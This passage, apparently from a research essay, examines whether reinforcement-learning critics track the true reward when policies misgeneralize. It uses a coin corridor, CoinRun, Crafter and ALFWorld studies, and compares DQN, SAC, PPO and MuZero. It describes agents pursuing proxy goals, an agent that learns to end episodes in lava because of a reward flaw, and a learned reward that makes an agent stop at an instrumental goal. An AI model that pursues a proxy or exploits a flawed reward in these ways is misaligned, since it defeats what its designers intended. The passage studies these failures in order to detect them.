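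A critic gains less from taking the coin's position into account as the exceptions become rarer. If the coin lies in cell 1 in a share α of episodes, the best critic that ignores its position has an error of 100α(1 − α) at cell 9. This error is about 0.1 when α is one in a thousand, and zero when the coin never moves.

Whether a network takes advantage of the gain also depends on how hard the coin is to detect. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as minimizing the combined length of two descriptions, one of the model and one of the data given the model. A coin detector lengthens the model's description once but shortens the data's description every time the simpler rule fails, so with enough data it reduces the combined length. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features in the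 order this account predicts.

Those tests used supervised learning, which only partly resembles a critic's regression because the critic's targets change with the policy and may include its own estimates. A proxy that nearly always predicts the true reward may also be harder to train out. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut becomes more available to a network as the shortcut's correlation with the correct label rises.

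### Why the actor can lag behind

Whenever the policy runs to the wrong end, the critic gets a training target of 0. The actor can learn to turn back only from episodes in which it happens to do so. If each step left has a probability of 0.01, the agent takes the two steps from cell 3 to cell 1 about once in 10,000 tries. Since the coin is in cell 1 in only one episode in fifty, the agent will reach it there about once in 500,000 episodes, and in that time the critic will get about 10,000 failures to learn from.

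The average actor update is correspondingly weak, even when the coin is in cell 1 and turning back is right. In those episodes, a first step left from cell 3 raises the chance of reaching the coin to about 1%, which gives that step an advantage of roughly 0.09. The factor p(1 − p) is about 0.01, so the average update towards turning back is less than 0.001.

A better critic does not help the actor learn more from its failures. With the coin in cell 1, a critic that ignores the coin outputs 9.8 at cell 9, so the last step right has an estimated advantage of about −9.8. But the 9.8 is a baseline, so its effect on the actor's updates cancels out on average. Once the critic uses the coin's position, it predicts the failure and outputs 0, so the last step right has an advantage of zero and produces no update.

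The policy also loses little by ignoring the coin. Turning back for it is worth 9 from cell 3, but only in 2% of episodes, so a policy that always runs right still earns about 97% of the best possible average return. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They scale returns to between 0 and 1 and treat any policy within ε of the best average return as an acceptable result of training. If the goal and the proxy conflict in at most a fraction ε of training levels, some acceptable policy pursues the proxy wherever it conflicts with the goal. The theorem does not imply that training will find such a policy.

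Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained PPO agents in three kinds of maze and varied how often the goal and the proxy conflicted. In two of them, the agents kept pursuing the proxy unless about 10% of levels contained a conflict. In the third, about 1% was enough to prevent this. Langosco and colleagues found that 2% was enough for the policy in CoinRun, where an agent that ignores the coin still sometimes runs into it. The policy can therefore learn from rare conflicts in some environments, but the corridor is harder for the actor because reaching the coin requires two unlikely steps in a row.

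### Conditions for a reward-tracking critic

For the critic to track the reward while the policy does not, the training returns must sometimes depend on the coin in a way that the proxy does not predict, but the best actions need not change. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. A corridor with no coin is non-distinguishing because every policy earns nothing there, so running right is as good as anything else. The critic's target there is still 0 instead of 10, so including some coinless episodes in training could train the critic to detect the coin while giving the policy no reason to change.

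Exploration must also be weak enough that the policy rarely discovers the reward it is missing. Weak exploration affects some methods for correcting misgeneralized goals too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that choose training levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible return and the policy's return. One version estimates the best possible return from the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level. It worked poorly in a maze with keys and chests, where agents seldom achieved high returns by chance in the levels that mattered. In the corridor, an agent that has never reached a coin in cell 1 has a highest return and a current return of 0, so its estimated regret would be 0, although its true regret is 9.

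The critic also needs an input that shows the coin and a network with enough capacity to represent the coin separately from the wall. Too little capacity in the actor can also produce a gap between the critic's value estimates and the policy's goal. The one-parameter actor in the corridor, for example, could not choose different directions for different coin positions, however much it explored. When the actor and critic share a torso, the policy can use features developed by the critic's training, but it won't necessarily use them.

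Even when all these conditions hold, the critic learns something narrower than "coins are good". From the 2% of episodes, it learns that a coin in cell 1 leads to a return of 0, because this policy never fetches that coin. The episodes also don't determine what the critic would output for a coin in cell 6, where no coin appeared in training.

### What it would mean for the critic to be aligned

In an exchange about agents that plan, the alignment researcher Steve Byrnes warned that an agent's value function might differ from its reward function. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, objected that the two should differ, because value also counts later rewards. If the reward is for being high up, for example, an agent near the top of a slide gets a high reward, but its position has a low value because it will soon be at the bottom.

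Byrnes replied that he meant a planner that imagines a whole course of events and then scores it, so the score should approximate the reward. Demski answered that reward and value functions differ even in that case. A reward function gives a number for each step of the imagined future, while a value function gives one number for the whole, including rewards after the imagined part ends. Byrnes accepted the correction. Demski considers a value function correct if it solves the Bellman equation for a given reward function and model of the world.

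No learned value function will be exactly correct, so they also discussed what would count as close enough. Demski suggested that an aligned value function should make good predictions reliably, not just on average, with a very low probability of catastrophic errors. He tried to express this as a distance, with the learned function closer to the true one than any catastrophically bad variant is. He admitted that this was a rough attempt.

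The corridor example shows why average error is a poor standard for a critic. The best critic that ignores the coin is wrong by only 0.2 in 98% of episodes, but by 9.8 in the rest. If those rare episodes were the dangerous ones, the critic would be badly wrong in all of them despite being accurate most of the time.

Byrnes doubted that closeness to the intended value function was quite the right measure. He considered an agent that does nothing whenever the expected value of acting is below zero. Such an agent could have a badly distorted value function and still be safe, provided that it gave every catastrophic action a negative value and was not motivated to modify itself in ways that undermined this. His proposal depends on the value function controlling what the agent does, and a PPO critic does not control the agent's actions.

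### High value for mere means

A correct value function also gives high values to states that earn no reward themselves but lead to reward. Cell 9 in the corridor has a value of 10 because the coin is one step away. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how much can go wrong if someone mistakes such a value for a reward.

Their example has three states. An agent in the common state receives a reward of 0 per step and has only a small chance, ε, of moving on each time it tries. It then reaches an instrumental goal, a means to an end, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay, or move to the terminal goal, which pays a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. The best policy keeps moving. The values below are for M = 20 and ε = 1/15, measured relative to the common state:

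| State | Reward | Relative value |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16.8 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.9 |

The instrumental goal has the lowest reward of the three, but its value is nearly as high as the terminal goal's because the agent has already finished the long wait. If a designer mixes these values into the true reward, then at these settings a mixture with about 13% value is enough to make staying at the instrumental goal forever the best policy under the mixed reward. The agent then earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average, instead of about 1.1. Marklund and colleagues prove that the same thing happens for any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, once M is large enough and ε is small enough.

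This mixing can arise when a system learns a reward function from human choices. A person comparing two clips of behaviour may prefer the one that ends in a more promising position, but the learning method treats the choice as reflecting only the rewards within the clips. In the extreme case that Marklund and colleagues analyse, people compare single steps from the same state, and the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. They cite an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent with a learned reward function climbed a ladder on the way to a key it needed to complete the level, then stayed at the top.

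Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they expect their definition of mixing to be too strict for most real cases. The theorem also concerns a reward function that an agent maximizes, not the critic in PPO. Still, the example shows why a high estimate from the critic does not identify what earns the reward. On the training levels, even a CoinRun critic that tracked the coin perfectly would give its highest estimates beside the end wall, because the character is about to reach the coin there. To tell whether a critic tracks the coin or the wall, a researcher has to move or remove the coin.

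## Value estimates as forecasts of the agent's own behaviour

Moving the coin shows which features affect a critic's estimates, but not which estimate is correct. A PPO critic estimates the on-policy value, so a correct estimate is a forecast of how much reward this agent will get if it keeps acting as it does now, and does not measure what the agent is trying to reach.

Ring (2021), in *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)*, uses "forecast" as another name for a general value function, which can predict signals other than reward, such as a sensor reading. *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019) lists the choices that define such a prediction: a signal to add up, a discount, and the policy whose behaviour the prediction concerns. For a CoinRun critic, these are the coin reward, a discount factor of 0.999 and the agent's own policy. *Understanding RL Vision* therefore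 interprets a CoinRun critic's output as the time-discounted probability that the agent will complete the level.

A critic's forecast for one policy may be wrong for another. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a way to train a critic before PPO begins, for an agent whose policy is already pretrained. The method runs that policy to collect new episodes, on the hypothesis that the critic's targets must come from the policy it evaluates.

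### A coin behind the start

Suppose the coin in the ten-cell corridor is now in cell 1, and the agent starts in cell 3 and always steps right. The coin is still worth 10, and the discount factor is still 0.9. The agent walks to cell 10 and collects nothing, so the accurate forecast is 0. A critic that bases its estimate on the distance to the end wall, seven steps away, outputs 10 × 0.9⁶ = 5.31, while one that uses the distance to the coin, two steps away, outputs 10 × 0.9 = 9.

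The optimal value V* is also 9, because an agent that stepped left twice would collect the coin. But 9 is the worst of the three estimates as a forecast of this agent's return. A researcher who hopes to find a critic that tracks the coin wherever it lies is therefore looking for one that forecasts this agent's return inaccurately.

The three critics compare as follows in cell 3, assuming that the coin-based critic outputs 0 when there is no coin:

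| Coin's position | Accurate forecast | Critic based on distance to coin | Critic based on distance to wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 10 | 5.31 | 5.31 | 5.31 |
| Cell 5 | 9 | 9 | 5.31 |
| Cell 1 | 0 | 9 | 5.31 |
| No coin | 0 | 0 | 5.31 |

With the coin in cell 5, the policy runs into it on the way to the wall, so the accurate forecast and the coin-based estimate are both 9. This test can identify a wall-based critic, but it cannot distinguish an accurate critic from a coin-based one. Removing the coin cannot distinguish them either. A researcher would have to put the coin where the agent could reach it but will pass it by.

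A low estimate near a reward is therefore ambiguous. The critic may not respond to the coin, or it may correctly predict that the policy will not collect it. Comparing estimates for several coin positions can help distinguish these cases. A critic that outputs 9 for a coin in cell 5 and 0 for a coin in cell 1 must be using the coin's position. If it outputs 0 for both, it is either insensitive to the coin or badly wrong about the policy, which does collect the coin in cell 5.

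### How accurate the forecasts are

Trained critics often forecast the agent's returns poorly, even on familiar states. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) compared an agent's value network with a much better approximation of V^π, fitted to five million state-action pairs from the current policy. Using the better approximation as a baseline made estimates of the policy gradient significantly less noisy, so the agent's own critic had failed to learn useful information about its returns.

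A more direct way to check a value estimate is to run the policy from the same state many times and average the returns. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, did this for a language model solving mathematics problems, with a reward based only on whether the final answer was correct. They stopped the model partway through an answer and sampled several continuations to estimate its chance of success from that point. This chance often changed sharply during an answer, while the critic's estimate barely moved and sometimes went in the opposite direction. In FrozenLake, a grid game where an agent must reach a goal without falling into holes, the critic's estimates became smoother and less accurate as the grid grew.

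Li and colleagues call this value flattening, and trace part of it to the training targets. Every state in an answer gets the same target, 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the answer is correct and the critic outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 at three points in it. Its mean squared error is 0.31, while a critic that outputs 0.5 at all three points has an error of 0.25. Over many answers, the error is still lowest when each estimate equals the true chance of success, but on any single answer, variation around the same average adds to the error. Neighbouring states also produce very similar updates, because they differ by a single token (a word or piece of a word). When Li and colleagues trained the critic on a few widely separated states per answer, its squared error fell by 36% at the point 30% of the way through an answer, by 11% at 60%, and by 21% at 90%.

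A critic's estimate may also change little when a reward comes within reach because its estimates have flattened, meaning that they vary less within an episode. Li and colleagues found that PPO critics became better at distinguishing successful answers from unsuccessful ones during training, even as their estimates varied less within each answer. A critic can therefore be informative about whole episodes but respond weakly to a change in a single state.

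Estimates can also be far too high in states that a researcher has edited. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested deep Q-network agents, which have no separate actor and choose the action with the highest estimated value. The agents played a version of Amidar, a game in which the player earns reward by travelling along every line segment of a grid while avoiding enemies. The researchers built a simulator that could start the game in states that normal play never produces. In one example, they filled in a single segment before the game began. This brought the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but its total reward fell by an order of magnitude.

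Witty and colleagues then compared the agent's value estimates with the returns it went on to collect. In unmodified games, the errors were small and roughly centred on zero. In edited states, and in states away from its usual path, the agent consistently overestimated its return. After some edits, it mostly stood still, although its estimates predicted more reward. So a critic that outputs 9 when the coin is behind the start may be tracking the coin, or it may be overestimating because the state is unfamiliar. Moving the coin to other positions would help distinguish these explanations, since a critic that tracks the coin should give lower estimates as the coin gets farther from the agent.

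### Counterfactual tests in Crafter

A counterfactual value test changes one part of a state, keeps the rest fixed and compares the critic's estimates. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes an early version for images, which perturbs small patches of the screen and maps the effects on the policy and the value estimate separately. The maps show where on the screen the policy and the value estimate are sensitive to changes, but a patch of pixels may not correspond to anything that matters in the game.

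*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, October 2026) reports the fullest recent set of tests on a PPO critic. The agent plays Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights creatures. It earns a reward of 1 the first time in an episode that it completes each of the game's 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, making an iron pickaxe and collecting a diamond. It also gains 0.1 for each point of health it gains and loses 0.1 for each point it loses. The agent receives the state as a list of symbols, so the researchers could remove a diamond or a tool without changing anything else.

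For each test, Naderi and colleagues selected suitable states from 10,000 episodes, made several edited versions of each, and used the game's rules to decide how the value estimates should rank. They call this ranking the expected ordering. The success rate is the proportion of cases in which the critic's estimates followed it.

| Test | Expected ordering | Cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
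| Inventory | A late-game inventory lowers the estimate in both early and late surroundings | 10,000 pairs | 89.1% |
| Diamond | A diamond with an iron pickaxe has the highest of four estimates | 3,483 states | 95.61% |
| Iron | Iron with a stone pickaxe has the highest of four estimates | 6,567 states | 87.67% |
| Plant | A ripe plant has a higher estimate than an unripe one | 1,883 states | 99.31% |

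In the diamond test, the four versions of each state combine a diamond or no diamond with an iron pickaxe or no iron pickaxe. The agent needs the pickaxe to collect the diamond. If the four estimates were in random order, the version with both would have the highest estimate 25% of the time. The 95.61% result rules out a critic that raises its estimate whenever a diamond is visible, because the increase depended on having the pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues excluded states in which the agent had the materials to make another pickaxe, because the estimate for an agent without one could then include rewards for both the pickaxe and the diamond.

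The critic's response to food and water also depended on the agent's condition. Naderi and colleagues measured how much its value estimate rose when water was visible, at low and high levels of health and thirst. In 82.25% of states, the increase was positive and largest when the agent was both thirsty and in poor health. The figure for food was 83.24%.

The diamond states all came from the moment before the agent collected its first diamond of the episode, so they resemble the corridor with the coin in cell 5. A forecast of the agent's return should be higher with both the diamond and the pickaxe, because this policy is about to collect the diamond. The optimal value should also be higher, and so should the estimate of a critic that tracks obtainable diamonds whatever the policy does. The test shows that the critic combines two facts about the game correctly, but not which of these quantities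 it approximates. The iron and plant tests have the same limitation, since their states also come from just before the agent collected the item.

Naderi and colleagues replaced the removed diamonds and iron with stone, which is not completely neutral because the agent can mine it. They also trained the main agent from only one random seed, so another training run might produce a critic that behaves differently.

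### Falling values and deaths in lava

The critic's estimates were high at the start of an episode and fell rapidly as the agent collected achievements. In one episode that Naderi and colleagues plotted, the agent had nearly everything except the diamond by step 300. The estimate stayed near zero until the agent found a diamond at step 610, when it rose briefly. A forecast should behave this way in a game with a limited supply of reward, because rewards already collected no longer count. A well-equipped agent can therefore have a lower value than one with nothing, even if every step so far has gone well.

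The agent has no memory, so the critic must estimate progress from the current observation. The inventory test indicates that it relies largely on the items the agent is carrying. This proxy works in normal play but can fail in edited states. If a researcher gives an agent late in the game an early inventory, the critic's estimate usually rises, even though the game will not reward the same achievements again and the agent has lost tools it might need for the diamond. The 89.1% success rate therefore measures how consistently the critic relies on inventory, and some of the estimates counted as successes are probably poor forecasts. Naderi and colleagues also report that a pickaxe can lower the estimate when common stone is nearby, because the negative effect of the extra item outweighs the benefit of the tool.

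Of the 10,000 episodes, 69.0% ended with the agent entering lava, including 78.0% of those in which it had collected a diamond. Lava ends the episode without a penalty, whereas losing health reduces reward. Once an agent has completed every achievement, its only way to earn more reward is to lose health and regain it, which is a net loss because of discounting. If it loses a point now and recovers it ten steps later, the discounted total is −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −0.01. Starving gives a considerably lower total. Ending the episode gives 0, so training can favour lava over continuing to play.

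Just before the agent entered lava, its food, water or energy was at two or below in 99.2% of cases, and the critic's estimate was negative in 71.84%. Naderi and colleagues call states with negative estimates "depressed", and suggest that the agent recognized that its health was about to decline. The estimates don't establish such a motive. If the agent were certain to step into lava next, an accurate forecast would be exactly 0. A negative estimate could mean that the policy still had some chance of continuing and losing health, or it could be a small error.

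Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, including in lava. It stopped ending its episodes in lava and became better at the two hardest achievements, collecting a diamond and eating a ripe plant. Under the original reward, entering lava could earn more than staying alive, so a flaw in the reward explains the original behaviour better than goal misgeneralization does.

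The change in reward altered both the policy's training and the returns the critic had to predict, so it does not show what goal the original policy had. Entering lava when food is low fits a goal of avoiding health loss, a goal of ending the episode, or a learned habit of heading for lava in certain conditions. A value near zero is compatible with all three. A researcher could distinguish them by placing food beside the lava to see which the agent approaches, or by removing the lava to see whether the agent looks for another quick way to die.

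Naderi and colleagues also repeated the achievement tests on versions of the agent saved during training. The critic's success rate on an expected ordering rose as the agent became better at collecting the corresponding achievement. This should happen if value estimates forecast the agent's own behaviour, because a diamond adds nothing to the expected return of an agent that never collects one. But the critic of such an agent also can't learn that diamonds earn reward, so the timing alone doesn't show what the critic tracks.

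### Separating a forecast from a goal

One way to reduce the policy's influence on a value is to fix the next action. The on-policy action value from the advantage formula, Q^π(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a and then follows its policy, so fixing the action helps only when the policy would complete the rest of the task. The optimal action value, Q*(s, a), as OpenAI defines it, instead assumes that the agent acts as well as possible after action a. With the agent in cell 3 and the coin in cell 1, stepping left has an optimal action value of 9. Its on-policy action value is 0, because under the policy the agent turns around in cell 2 and walks away from the coin.

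In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with PPO on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. The only reward was 1 for completing the task, with no discounting, so a state's value was the current policy's probability of completing the task from there. At every step, the policy proposed four actions. The researchers tried each distinct action in a copy of the environment, and the agent took the one that led to the state with the highest critic estimate.

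The agent completed 70.4% of tasks this way, compared with 54.4% when it took a single sampled action and 56.9% when it took the most common of the four. When it used the copies only to spot actions that finished the task immediately, and otherwise took the most common action, it completed 59.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the critic's estimates of unfinished tasks. The critic contained information about which actions would help that the policy's choices did not reflect.

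Gao and colleagues also checked these estimates against what happened next. They took pairs of actions available in the same state, played three continuations after each action, and kept the 195 pairs in which the two actions had different success rates. The critic ranked 57% of these pairs correctly, slightly better than chance. Accuracy rose to 71% for the quarter of pairs whose two estimates differed most. In 12 pairs, one action led to success in all three continuations and the other in none, and the critic ranked 11 of these pairs correctly.

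A policy that is still learning can pursue the same outcome as its critic but choose worse actions than the ones the critic rates highest, so this gap doesn't imply that the two had different goals. Gao and colleagues trained the policy for one pass on the critic's comparisons of possible actions, with a learned model predicting each action's result. The policy's success rate when acting alone then rose from 57.1% to 65.3%, so it could learn some of what it was missing.

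A second approach is to learn values for a policy that the agent doesn't follow. White, Modayil and Sutton did this in *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (2012), using a mobile robot with 53 sensors. While the robot moved mostly at random around a small pen, it learned 795 predictions about five other policies, each repeating a single action, such as rotating clockwise. To test the predictions, they interrupted the random behaviour, made the robot follow one of the five policies for five seconds, and compared the sensor readings with the predictions. On average, the predictions accounted for a substantial part of the variation in the results.

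In the corridor, a researcher could train a second value head to predict the return from always stepping left. With the coin in cell 1, its correct output in cell 3 is 9. A low output would be an error, because this head isn't predicting the return from the actual policy, which steps right. But the head needs experience of stepping left. White and colleagues weight each update by the probability of the chosen action under the target policy, divided by its probability under the policy the robot is following. Here the target policy never steps right, so the weight for a step right is zero. An agent that always steps right would therefore provide no usable data, and the researcher would have to make it explore.

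The third approach is to take control of the agent and measure the reward directly. Forcing two steps left from cell 3 gives a return of 9, while leaving the policy in control gives 0, which shows that the agent could have reached the reward. Reading the critic during the forced steps adds little, because an accurate on-policy forecast in cell 2 is still 0. That forecast is the return expected if the policy resumes control from cell 2, where it would step right.

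These methods can show what reward is available and whether a critic contains information about it, but identifying the policy's goal still requires giving the policy a choice between possible goals and observing where it goes. In Crafter, a combined test could start with an agent that carries an iron pickaxe, has not yet collected a diamond, and reliably walks away from one nearby. Removing the diamond should barely change the critic's estimate if the critic forecasts the agent's behaviour accurately, but should lower it by nearly 1 if the critic tracks obtainable diamonds regardless of the policy. Forcing the agent to collect the diamond would confirm that the reward was available, and moving the diamond around would show whether the policy was avoiding it, ignoring it or heading for something else.

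## How much room each type of reinforcement learning leaves for divergence

How far an agent's behaviour can depart from its value estimates depends partly on whether and how the method uses a learned value. PPO's critic plays no part in choosing actions after training. Other methods use a learned value every time the agent acts, and some have no learned value at all.

The differences show up if a researcher removes the coin from the ten-cell corridor and extends the corridor to cell 15. In training, entering cell 10 ended the episode, so the agent has never acted from cell 10 or beyond. Suppose its value estimates are 9 in cell 8, 10 in cell 9, 7 in cell 10 and 5 in cell 11. The first two come from training, and the other two are assumptions because training does not constrain them. When the agent reaches cell 9, its estimate is at its highest, and continuing to cell 10 would take it to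 a lower one. The CoinRun agent was in a similar position when Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable.

### Acting on the highest estimate

Deep Q-learning (DQN) trains a network to estimate the value of each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate:

a = argmax_a Q(s, a)

The training target for an action is r + γ max_{a'} Q(s', a'), the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Except for occasional random actions to explore during training, the agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value, in unfamiliar states as well as familiar ones.

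An agent that always takes its highest-rated action can still move into states with lower estimated values. In cell 9, the estimates are 10 for stepping right, which led to the coin in training, and 8.1 for stepping left, so the agent steps right and leaves the state with its highest value. In cell 10, the network might output 7 for right and 6 for left, so the agent keeps going right. Its best estimate falls from 10 to 7 and then to 5.

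These outputs contradict each other. Stepping left from cell 10 leads back to cell 9, so it should be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and an agent with consistent estimates would turn round. Training enforces this consistency only for steps in the training data. Comparing the two action estimates in each cell would show that the agent's behaviour still follows its estimates. A researcher who recorded only one value per state would see the estimates fall as the agent advanced and might wrongly conclude that its behaviour had departed from them.

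Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, observe that Q-learning can work well even though its value estimates are very inaccurate in practice. Adding the same error to the estimated value of every action in a state doesn't change which action the agent chooses.

A low value estimate is easier to interpret in DQN than in PPO, because DQN's targets estimate the optimal value rather than the value under the current policy. A DQN agent whose estimates were all correct would turn back for a coin behind it, so an estimate near zero for turning back is a mistake. A PPO critic's estimate near zero might be correct, because the current policy might not turn back.

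An agent whose behaviour matches its estimates can still pursue a proxy. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical assistant that learns to book flights from a user's past choices. It finds weights for cost, number of stops and night flights that explain those choices, then books the flight with the highest score. The user's own weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 explain the training choices equally well, but an assistant that learns them books the worst flight available in the test. The assistant maximizes a learned reward rather than a value function, but its decision rule has the same form as DQN's. Anyone who read the weights and knew what the user wanted could spot the fault before the assistant booked anything.

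### Training an actor to find the highest estimate

A robot that sets its motors to any of a continuous range of torques can't list every action and compare the estimates. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and soft actor-critic (SAC) therefore train an actor to output an action that the critic rates highly. DDPG's actor outputs a single action, μ_θ(s), and each update moves that action up the slope of the critic's estimate:

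θ ← θ + β ∇_a Q(s, a) ∇_θ μ_θ(s), at a = μ_θ(s)

SAC's actor outputs a probability distribution over actions. Its updates raise the average of Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s), where the second term rewards randomness. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes the method as a cycle of "soft policy evaluation and improvement steps". Evaluation trains the critic, and improvement moves the actor towards actions with high value estimates.

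After training, the agent acts on the actor's output alone. In states that training covered, many updates have moved that output towards the action the critic rates highest. The actor has had no such updates for a new state, so it may choose a different action there.

Suppose the corridor agent can move any distance between a full step left (−1) and a full step right (+1). In cell 10, the critic outputs 7 for −1 and 5 for +1. A rule that chose the action with the highest estimate would send the agent left. But the actor has output +1 in every cell it trained on, and if it outputs +1 here too, the agent will keep moving right.

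A researcher can measure this gap in a single state by finding the highest estimate for any action and subtracting the estimate for the action the actor chose. Here the gap is 2. A large gap could also mean that the critic overestimates an action that it has rarely seen, in which case the actor's choice may be better.

The way actors learn suggests that they miss the maximum more often in new states, but direct measurements are lacking. SAC agents fail when a misleading correlation breaks. *Seeing is not Believing* (2023) tested SAC on eight tasks built around such correlations, some between relevant and irrelevant parts of the state and others between two relevant parts. SAC scored between 0.08 and 0.81, while a variant designed to resist these correlations scored between 0.61 and 1.04. We can't tell from these scores whether the critic had also learned the correlation or the actor had failed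 to follow a sound critic.

### Scoring actions after the agent has taken them

PPO and its simpler relative A2C (advantage actor-critic) sample each action from the policy, π(a|s), and use the critic afterwards to estimate the action's advantage. The actor's update never moves the policy towards the critic's highest estimate, even in familiar states. The policy's goal can therefore diverge from the critic's value estimates more easily than in DDPG or SAC.

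In the longer corridor, the policy steps right from cell 9, as it always has, and then right again from cell 10. The critic's outputs fall from 10 at cell 9 to 7 at cell 10 and 5 at cell 11. This critic doesn't estimate the values of actions, but a researcher with a copy of the environment can compare them by looking one step ahead. From cell 10, moving left has a discounted value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and moving right has a discounted value of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The agent keeps moving right even though turning back has the higher estimated value.

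If training continued in this corridor, the policy would soon stop changing. The step from cell 9 to cell 10 has a TD error of 0.9 × 7 − 10 = −3.7, so the first updates would make stepping right less likely. Meanwhile, the critic would learn that the corridor contains no reward. Once all its outputs reached zero, the TD errors would be zero too, and the agent might still run right.

A critic that diverges further from the policy's goal isn't more likely to track the intended objective. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let PPO agents in CoinRun ask a supervisor for help. Agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after making mistakes, and further tests suggested that this internal state did not represent the coin at all. If the features that feed a critic contain nothing about the coin, its estimates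 can't respond to the coin, however far they diverge from the policy's goal.

### Learning without a critic

REINFORCE scores each action by the return that followed it:

θ ← θ + β G_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t|s_t)

The policy can misgeneralize just as a PPO policy can, but it has no value estimate to diverge from. The agent walks on to cell 15, and its behaviour is the only evidence about its goal. The corridor contains no reward, so every return is zero and further training there would not change the policy.

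Adding a learned baseline to REINFORCE creates a critic, which leaves the same room for divergence as in A2C. Some methods for language models instead use the average return of a group of sampled answers as the baseline, so they have no critic to estimate the value of a new state.

### Searching before acting

An agent that plans uses its value estimates again at the moment of choice. MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, is the best-known example with a learned model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes how it turns an observation into a hidden state, from which it predicts a policy and a value. According to *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021), the model learns to predict rewards, values and actions, and the agent selects its action by a tree search over those predictions.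 In simplified form, a search that looks n steps ahead takes the first action of the sequence that maximizes

r_t + γ r_{t+1} + … + γⁿ V(s_{t+n})

where the rewards and final state are predictions.

Suppose the corridor agent has an accurate simulator and searches one step ahead. From cell 9, moving right is worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 and moving left is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the agent moves left to cell 8. It then returns to cell 9 and keeps moving between the two. The search keeps the agent near the peak in its value estimates, which a PPO agent would leave.

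With a learned model, the agent may leave the peak. In training, stepping right from cell 9 always produced a reward of 10. If the model still predicts that reward, the agent steps into cell 10 to collect a coin that isn't there. From there, going back is worth 9 and going on only 4.5, so it returns and tries again. The value network alone would not explain the first step, because the agent takes it for the reward the model predicts.

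*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses a related fault called delusional planning, in which agents pursue targets that their own models have hallucinated. It treats goal misgeneralization as one form of delusional planning.

An agent's behaviour can also diverge from its value estimates if its search is short. MuZero's policy predictions determine which branches the search examines first, so with few simulations the choice of action may depend more on those predictions than on the value estimates. A longer search removes this gap but makes the agent better at pursuing whatever its estimates favour. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly argues that if the learned reward is systematically biased, better predictions of actions' consequences could worsen goal misgeneralization.

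| Type | How the agent chooses | How values and behaviour can separate | What a reading can show | Longer corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Highest Q(s, a) | Random exploration only | The agent's own ranking of actions, right or wrong | Takes the highest-rated action, even into a lower-valued cell |
| DDPG, SAC | Output of an actor trained to maximize Q(s, a) | The actor misses the maximum in new states | The gap between the best-rated action and the chosen one | May go on although turning back has a higher estimate |
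| PPO, A2C | Sample from π(a\|s) | Policy and critic generalize by different routes | State values along the path, but no ranking of actions without a simulator | Goes on while the estimates fall |
| REINFORCE | Sample from π(a\|s) | No learned values to compare | Nothing | Goes on |
| Search with a value network | Best result of a search over predicted rewards and values | Short searches that follow the policy's predictions | What the search favours, if combined with the model's predictions | Stays near the peak |

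### When policy gradients and Q-learning coincide

The table separates methods that researchers have shown to be mathematically equivalent under some conditions. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel showed such an equivalence for entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, in which the agent is penalized for departing from a reference policy, π̄. The penalty is a temperature, τ, times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If π̄ chooses actions uniformly at random, the penalty works as a bonus for randomness.

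With this cost, the best response to a set of action values is no longer to take the highest every time. It is the Boltzmann policy:

π(a|s) = π̄(a|s) exp[(Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ]

where V(s) = τ log E_{a∼π̄}[exp(Q(s, a)/τ)] makes the probabilities add up to 1. In cell 5 of the original corridor, stepping right is worth 1.25 more than stepping left. Given those values and a uniform π̄, the policy steps right with probability 0.78 at τ = 1, and almost always at τ = 0.1.

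Soft Q-learning fits Q to a target y by reducing the squared error ½(Q − y)². The proof rearranges the Boltzmann formula to give

Q(s, a) = V(s) + τ log[π(a|s) / π̄(a|s)]

and substitutes this into the error. The expected gradient then splits into two parts:

−τ Δ_t ∇ log π(a_t|s_t) + τ² ∇KL  and  ∇ ½(V(s_t) − V̂_t)²

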